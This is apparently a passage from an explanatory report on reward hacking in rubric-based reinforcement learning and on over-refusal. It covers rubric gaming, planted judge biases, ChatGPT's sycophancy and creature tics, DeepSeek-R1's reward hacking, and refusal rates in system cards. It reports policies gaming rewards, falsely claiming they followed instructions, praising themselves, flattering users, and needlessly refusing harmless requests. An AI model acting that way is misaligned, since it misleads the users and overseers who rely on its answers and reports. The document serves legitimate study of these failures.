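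The team also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. The most common, at 33%, was crediting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Judges also credited claims that a response only implied, or accepted a response because it was on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

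### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Next, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubrics. They had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the base model, the policy before this training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not.

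The ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, show where the trained policy had got worse:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The stronger judge still helped, because training with the weak one roughly doubled the overall loss in medicine. But the instructions for the comparison without a rubric favoured the base model's shorter answers. They told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is a defensible standard for medical advice. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points.

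The likely cause is that the rubrics mainly rewarded the inclusion of content. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to content or features that a response should contain, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the policy met more of the criteria that reward content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those that penalise faults, while its answers nearly tripled in length.

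The share of criteria that the policy met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, while the panel's safety rating for the answers as a whole fell slightly. One of the disclaimer criteria requires the response to advise the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action, which a stock sentence can do on almost any medical question.

The team acknowledges that these are correlations. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) goes further by keeping the wording of the criteria fixed and changing only how the reward combines them.

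### When cheap points replace the important one

That study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which doctors had written to check whether an answer gets the main decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

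Before any training, the team had edited the base model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore earn a higher reward overall by leaving out that recommendation and adding a medical term.

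The team then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. Without any rewording, this raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, ProRubric, reached 36.8. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something such as delaying urgent care. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score worked about as well, at 36.7, so the benefit doesn't depend on all-or-nothing credit. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made almost no difference.

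This is good evidence that adding up separate criteria causes part of the damage, but none of these changes brought the policy back to the base model's 54.1. The reward still sums the groups' scores, so a policy can make up for failing one group by passing another. In the fireworks rubric, grouping the explanation, the standards and the warning would leave the full answer at 0.6. A failure clause that cancelled the group if the reply included the circuit's figures would reduce the full answer's score to zero, below the hard refusal's.

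Grouping criteria also makes the judge's task harder, because a group is in effect a criterion with many parts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a third of the wrongly credited criteria had two parts, and the response met only one of them.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for when to stop, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy behaves with and without the rubric in its instructions:

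1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and draw ten responses to each test prompt.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to these responses with the rubric present.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate it again for the same responses.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all the responses.

For example, if the log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. The negative of this gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy prompted with the rubric and the policy prompted without it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

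In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, at about the point where the panel's reward peaked, while the training judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. In the three medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best value would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13% below its peak. Stopping at the training judge's best score would have left it between 0.45% and 1.81% below, so the gap was the better stopping signal, but its benefit in these runs was small.

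The gap measures progress towards satisfying the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric itself is flawed. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but the panel preferred the base model when judging without the rubric.

### Rubric Dropout

Another approach is to make the target less predictable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, first measured how badly the ordinary method fails. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini supplied the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, supplied the gold score. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gold score rose and fell as in the original gold-model curve, even though training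 used a written rubric. A stricter gold judge would explain lower scores throughout, but a constant difference in strictness can't explain the fall after the peak.

At every training step, Rubric Dropout removes a random part of each rubric, often 30% or 50% of its criteria, but always keeps at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the response meets. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

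All the responses to one prompt must be scored on the same reduced rubric because GRPO rewards each response for scoring above the others in its group. Suppose two identical answers meet criteria A and B but miss C and D. If one were scored on A and B and the other on C and D, they would get 1 and 0, and training would reinforce one and discourage the other. With one random selection of criteria, or mask, for the whole group, they get the same score.

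Dropout might discourage shortcuts because it gives broad improvements a steadier signal than a trick aimed at one criterion. Suppose one response leads its group through a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads through four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both responses lead by 2 points on average, but the first loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in 16. Yang and colleagues offer this reasoning as an intuition and don't claim to have established it as the cause.

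The table shows gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Test | Ordinary training, peak | Ordinary training, late | Half the criteria dropped, peak | Half the criteria dropped, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout improved the late scores by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would still produce a much better policy than training with dropout for 600 steps. Finding that peak requires a gold judge or some other stopping signal, so dropout is most useful to a developer who has neither.

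The medical gain is also small enough to be due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated a dropout run in only one setting, a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training. The gain in science is larger, and dropping 30% of the criteria produced almost the same improvement. Part of the decline in science may come from truncation, because every late response from the ordinary run reached the length limit.

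Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward a clear structure, dropping each with a 50% chance removes the whole requirement only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It raised the late score by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

### Planting a bias in the judge

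In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's quirks a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a quirk themselves. They took an ordinary rubric score and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the response. The feature was certain words, a particular format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the response itself. Because they recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus.

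Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The features it found early were those that already tended to appear in good responses. The team measured this with an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, which is above 1 if a feature is more common in good responses than in others:

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
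| Health questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The order is the same in both tasks, although six runs of one small model can't establish a general rule. A likely reason is that training for good responses also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them, so the policy produces the feature and receives the bonus more often.

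Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. No problem was visible for more than 400 steps, so a short test would have missed it.

The same habit can arise even when nobody introduces it deliberately. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a policy trained with a rubric-based reward model explicitly claimed in 56 of 541 responses to have followed the instructions, compared with 1 for the base model. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. The study's own judge can use tools, so it checks a word limit with a program that counts the words, regardless of what the response claims.

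### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find a rubric's gaps before a policy does. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but is still bad. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. This process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric gives full marks because it checks only the capital.

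The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, 3.1 points above the best competing method. On the safety set, their accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 89.9% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. Since padding and heavy formatting are common ways to exploit a rubric, this is indirect evidence that the repairs reduced hacking. The team didn't track a gold score during training, so the results don't show whether quality would still peak and fall.

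### Refusal policies written as rubrics

The closest test on refusals comes from *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), which used rubrics to train agents that use software tools. The criteria cover tool choice, tool inputs, and the safety and helpfulness of the final response. Programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused, which needs a judge model. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9% with the rubrics, compared with 24.2% for a simpler method that, on harmful requests, rewarded only refusing without using any tools. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was much smaller, with scores of 24.8% for the rubrics and 26.4% for the simpler method.

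These results show that a rubric can make agents safer, but Loye and colleagues barely examined over-refusal. Only 118 of their 2,353 training tasks were harmless, and they measured usefulness with a general function-calling benchmark, which is a poor test of how an agent treats harmless requests that look dangerous. When they removed the helpfulness criteria, usefulness fell by 2.1 points and safety rose slightly, as one would expect if those criteria were limiting needless refusals. They report results after three passes through the data but don't plot proxy and gold scores during training.

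The experiments on medical and scientific questions still suggest that a refusal rubric would be weak where one criterion has two parts. Given "declines and gives no operational detail", for example, a judge may give credit for the apology alone. Breaking the policy into single propositions, as Mu and colleagues did, avoids this error, but the reward then has to combine many separate scores.

Criteria that reward content would matter more for safe partial answers than for hard refusals. Rule-Based Rewards penalise extra content in a hard refusal, so a policy gains nothing by adding disclaimers. A rubric for safe partial answers would probably give points for warnings, alternatives and referrals to professionals. A policy could learn to attach all three to every reply, including replies to harmless questions such as how to kill a Linux process.

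The planted-bias results suggest that stock apologies are a particular risk. Nearly every correct refusal of a harmful request contains some form of apology, so if a judge scores one wording even slightly higher, the policy may learn to use it early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues didn't test this, and none of their planted features was a refusal phrase.

Rubric Dropout would need a change before anybody used it on refusals. Whenever the mask removed the criterion about leaving out the circuit's figures, the dangerous full answer to the fireworks request would earn full marks and the hard refusal would earn nothing. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that some criteria could be exempt from removal, but they haven't tested this. An exempt criterion would again be a fixed target, and a policy could learn to satisfy it by refusing everything.

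## Has this happened in released systems?

Training rewards have led to unwanted behaviour in released models, but the two best-documented cases concern style and flattery, not refusals. In both, OpenAI traced a change in ChatGPT's behaviour to the rewards it had used. DeepSeek also saw reward hacking while building its R1 model, and limited the part of training where it occurred. Developers publish refusal test results for finished models but say little about the rewards used to train them.

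### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, a single use was harmless, and the company was not very concerned.

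Their use rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which came with an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about science. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses did.

These figures alone don't show that the reward was responsible, because the instruction already asked for playful language. OpenAI got better evidence by using Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning responses to the same task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

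OpenAI doesn't give the size of the difference, but even a small one can matter when the KL penalty is weak. The comparison also can't show that the reward favoured the word itself, because responses that mentioned a goblin may have been more playful throughout, and playfulness was the quality the reward was meant to encourage. The policy could learn to use the word either way. In the planted-bias experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, policies were quickest to exploit features that already tended to accompany good responses.

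OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But when it tracked the words over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instruction. Reusing the model's responses as training data could then carry the habit from one model to the next:

1. The reward favours playful responses, and some of these mention goblins.
2. Reinforcement learning makes the policy mention goblins more often, with or without the Nerdy instruction.
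3. The developer uses some of the policy's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model trained on these examples learns to imitate them, goblins included.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A KL penalty does not protect against the fourth step, because by then the goblins are already part of the starting policy. Removing them would increase the divergence from that policy.

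OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the reused data from that of any rewards still in place when training began. As a stopgap, it added an instruction to Codex not to talk about creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

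The same thing could happen to the wording of refusals. If training rewarded a particular apology on harmful prompts, the apology could spread to other prompts and then, through reused data, to later models. Developers who test for over-refusal would probably notice if refusals spread to harmless requests, because a refusal replaces the answer, whereas a goblin is only added to it. They might not notice the same apology appearing in every correct refusal, because each refusal looks fine on its own. The goblin case makes this plausible but isn't evidence that it has happened.

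### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals, which cover things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI believes these changes together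 weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen without any change to the primary signal itself. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the users' ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher:

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Lead of the candid reply |
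|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +0.4 |
| 70% | 30% | +0.1 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.2 |

Once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, training favours flattery. A small increase in that weight and another small change might each seem harmless when tested alone, even though together they would make training favour flattery. OpenAI says that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own. But it calls its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it remains uncertain how much the new ratings signal contributed.

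Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests the company used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the launch process. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive results from users, and it launched the update.

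OpenAI's A/B test was a poor safeguard in this case because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the proxy reward. A policy trained to earn approval should do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers have become worse in other ways.

By the Sunday after the rollout, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

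OpenAI then promised to treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to refine its training to discourage sycophancy and to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback. It didn't say whether the thumbs ratings would remain part of the reward.

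A reward based on approval would probably push a model towards refusing too little rather than too much. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full answers even when playing somebody with malicious intentions, and real users may well give a thumbs-down to a justified refusal.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a harmful case of excessive agreement. A user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that would celebrate hunger and dizziness. According to Bloomberg, ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". It should have given a soft refusal. A count of over-refusals would not have detected this failure, though a single exchange can't show how much more common such replies became after the update.

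### DeepSeek-R1 and its 400 steps

DeepSeek's case is closer to the published curves because the team plotted the reward against a separate measure of performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained mainly on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. For those tasks, the team used rules and test cases instead of reward models because it had found that policies tend to hack reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning.

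Other requests, such as writing tasks, have no answer that a program can check, so the team trained two reward models:

| | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66,000 pairs of responses | Responses to 106,000 prompts |
| Labels | Which response is better | Safe or unsafe |
| What it scores | The final answer only | The reasoning and the answer |

DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each helpfulness pair four times, with the two responses in random order. The team averaged the judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 point. It also matched the overall length of the preferred and rejected responses, which should stop the reward model from learning to favour longer ones.

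DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness data or the safety data, and only the matching reward model scored the response. The safety labels distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones but don't rank two safe responses. A reward model that learned this distinction perfectly would give a bare refusal and a careful partial answer the same score, so training on that score wouldn't push the policy towards the more useful one. OpenAI's safe-completion reward instead multiplies safety by helpfulness on every prompt. DeepSeek's safety reward model also sees the policy's reasoning, which creates the incentive for concealment that OpenAI tried to avoid.

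Guo and colleagues used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. They report that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking, and show a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy did worse on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems.

Codeforces is a useful check because test cases, rather than another model, determine whether a program is correct. The falling curve shows that the policy was getting worse at programming, an ability the developers cared about, and Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to flaws in the reward model. The plot doesn't show whether replies to ordinary questions had also become less helpful, and it doesn't include refusals.

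The KL penalty was too weak to restrain the model much. Its coefficient was 0.001 in the first stage, and the team kept most of that stage's settings for the last one. If the coefficient was one of them, the standard formula implies that a reward lead of just 0.01 points multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000. In the first stage, the team also replaced the reference policy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. The limit on the number of steps probably restrained the model more.

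In the last stage, the released model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests with a GPT-4 model as judge, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. Part of the Arena-Hard gain may come from training that resembled the test, because the team used Arena-Hard's prompt format to produce the comparisons for its helpfulness model. The same stage included a lot of training on reasoning tasks, so we can't credit the improvement to the 400 steps alone.

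### Refusals by the policy and refusals by a filter

The team also tested R1 on 1,120 questions covering 28 kinds of risk, half in Chinese and half in English. It used GPT-4o to sort the replies into unsafe answers, safe answers that addressed the risks, and rejections, meaning refusals that offered nothing relevant. DeepSeek regards a rejection as worse than a safe answer but better than an unsafe one.

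| Model | Unsafe answers | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

The risk control system is separate from the policy. It checks each user message against a list of keywords and sends matching conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which reviews the reply under written safety standards. The system can then retract the reply. It raised the rejection rate by almost 22 percentage points, so roughly four in five rejections came from this system rather than from anything the policy had learned through its reward.

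R1 alone rarely refused and often gave unsafe answers, the opposite of what we would expect from a policy that had learned to refuse everything. But these questions were chosen for their risks, so the table doesn't show how often R1 refused harmless requests.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave unsafe answers at similar rates, but o1 rejected 14 times as many questions, so a high rejection rate wasn't necessary for that level of safety. We can't tell from the table whether o1's extra rejections came from its training or from outside filters. OpenAI had taught the o-series to choose between complying and refusing, but the results for other companies' models also include the effects of any outside filters.

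The distinction still matters for newer models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes how people using Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API received an outright refusal when the safeguards around the model raised a flag. An evaluator who counted these refusals as the policy's own would overestimate the effect of its training.

### Over-refusal in the system cards of 2026

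Developers usually publish the results of their safety tests in a system card, or model card. Anthropic's models have very low over-refusal rates. *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.04% of harmless requests related to child safety, compared with 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.01% of those related to disordered eating.

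Progress hasn't been steady. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The 0.23% rate is still low, about one request in 430, but such rates depend heavily on the prompts. Lu and colleagues found much higher rates for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

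Anthropic's later results from 2026 show how over-refusal can move separately from safety, or against it:

| Source and model | Harmless requests | Harmful or sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June: Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low over-refusal | Similar to earlier models, with some worse replies about suicide and self-harm |
| Anthropic, June: Sonnet 5, coding tests on cybersecurity | More over-refusal than Sonnet 4.6 | Much more reliable refusals than Sonnet 4.6 |
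| Anthropic, July: Opus 5 | Among the lowest over-refusal of recent models | High rates of harmless replies, though some were too long and detailed |
| Anthropic, September: Mythos 5.1 | Rare over-refusal | Undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models |

Sonnet 5's results are what we would expect if training had made the model more likely to refuse any request about cybersecurity, much like adding a point to the score of every refusal in the earlier example. A reward that overrates refusals could cause this, and so could a deliberate decision to accept more over-refusal in return for fewer successful attacks. We can't distinguish between these causes from the rates alone.

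Google publishes less precise results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports better safety and tone than Gemini 3 Pro, with unjustified refusals still low. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card describes that model as similar to its predecessor, also with few unjustified refusals. The scores come from automated tests and show the change from an earlier model in percentage points. A drop of half a point could be from 1% to 0.5% or from 20% to 19.5%, so a reader needs the earlier model's rate to know how often the new one refuses.

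OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in this trade-off. Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgemental caveats. Counting caveats is useful because a model can lecture the user without refusing.

The company ran its safety tests without the outside safeguards, so the results should reflect the policy itself. It built its main benchmark from difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that its error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also trained Astra to refuse more readily when users are flagged as potentially high risk. Astra might therefore answer a harmless question about a dual-use topic for one user and refuse it for another, and a single over-refusal rate wouldn't show that difference.

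OpenAI has linked refusals to reward design most clearly in explaining its move to safe-completions. The *GPT-5* system card presents that move as a response to the brittleness of refusal training. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning, but it describes them as part of general alignment work and does not connect them to the fall in over-refusal. Astra's better results could come from a better reward, different data or a more capable model.

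## What reduces over-optimisation, and at what cost?

Remedies can change the training algorithm, the reward model, the way rewards are combined or the data. Newer methods try to identify what the policy has learned from a reward and then remove the unwanted part. Companies rarely publish tests of individual remedies on released models, so most of the evidence comes from research on policies with at most 8 billion parameters.

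### The KL penalty and early stopping

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty does anything that stopping training earlier would not.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't reduce over-optimisation, and switched it off for the rest of their experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a stronger judge found about the same amount of reward hacking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. The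 penalty shrinks the region in which the policy searches, but it doesn't correct the reward there.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got a different result. They trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions and stopped every run early, so the penalty had to add something to early stopping. These are the win rates against reference answers:

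| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Early stopping only | With a KL penalty | With gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because the team tried it at several strengths and kept the best, while the runs without a penalty had no such setting to tune. Still, a gain of 8.6 points for the largest model seems too big to dismiss.

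The algorithms may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO already discourages large moves away from the most recent policy, which indirectly slows the growth of the KL divergence. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, and in that case the algorithm does not discourage such moves. An explicit penalty could therefore have had a larger effect in their experiments.

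Whether the penalty helps or hurts accuracy depends on how reliable the reward is. On grade-school mathematics problems, training with a program that checked the answers raised the smallest model's accuracy to 52.1% without a penalty but only 44.2% with one. When a small language model judged the answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to earn undeserved reward with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one.

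Gradient regularisation, the method in the last column, penalises how steeply the reward changes instead of distance. If a tiny change to the policy changes the reward sharply, the policy is probably exploiting a quirk, since true quality seldom changes that abruptly. The method estimates steepness by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted parameters. In one experiment this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the responses.

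Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a reward peak that is flat but wrong. Stock refusals may be an example. If every short apology scores well on any prompt that mentions chemicals, rewording the apology barely changes the score, so the method has little steepness to penalise.

Early stopping needs no change to the training algorithm, but the developer has to know when to stop. A gold judge can show this, but for rubric training the self-internalization gap is a cheaper signal. Aouad and colleagues' rule for matching the KL budget to the number of comparisons gives a rough ceiling but doesn't identify when to stop a particular run.

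### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine the scores. The first takes the mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, so that disagreement costs points. Here is how they treat some invented scores, with half the variance subtracted in the last column:

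| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful partial answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Poor answer that one member overrates | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.69 |
| Needless refusal that all five overrate | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

The mean ranks the poor answer above the partial one because one member gave the poor answer a 7. Both cautious rules correct that mistake, but none of the three rules detects the overrated refusal.

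Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with open models and a policy of 1.4 billion parameters. They also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 draws, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

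Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the policy noticeably worse. An ensemble can therefore be worth using because it allows a lighter penalty.

The table's last row needs a different remedy. Each member's score is the sum of the true quality, an error that all members share, and an error of its own. Averaging five members cuts the variance of the individual errors to a fifth if they are independent, but leaves the shared error unchanged. Disagreement between members doesn't reflect the shared error either, because that error shifts every score by the same amount. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point formally, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that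 training on a growing ensemble converges to the optimal policy for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the separately pretrained ensembles left some forms of reward hacking in place, because all their members made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators improved at mathematics for a while, then began to produce patterns of reasoning that most evaluators scored highly even though the solutions were wrong, so the ensemble's reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

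Five reward models trained on comparisons in which refusals nearly always win will probably share the same error and overrate refusals. The lowest-score rule adds another risk, because the strictest model alone determines the score. If four models score a partial answer highly and the fifth gives a low score to any help with fireworks, the answer gets the fifth model's score.

The main expense of an ensemble of reward models is pretraining each one separately, and storage also adds up. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models of 2 billion parameters each took about 90 gigabytes in total. Sharing one frozen base and training only ten small output layers reduced this to 9.34 gigabytes. But models that share a base are even less likely to make different mistakes.

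### Pessimistic reward models

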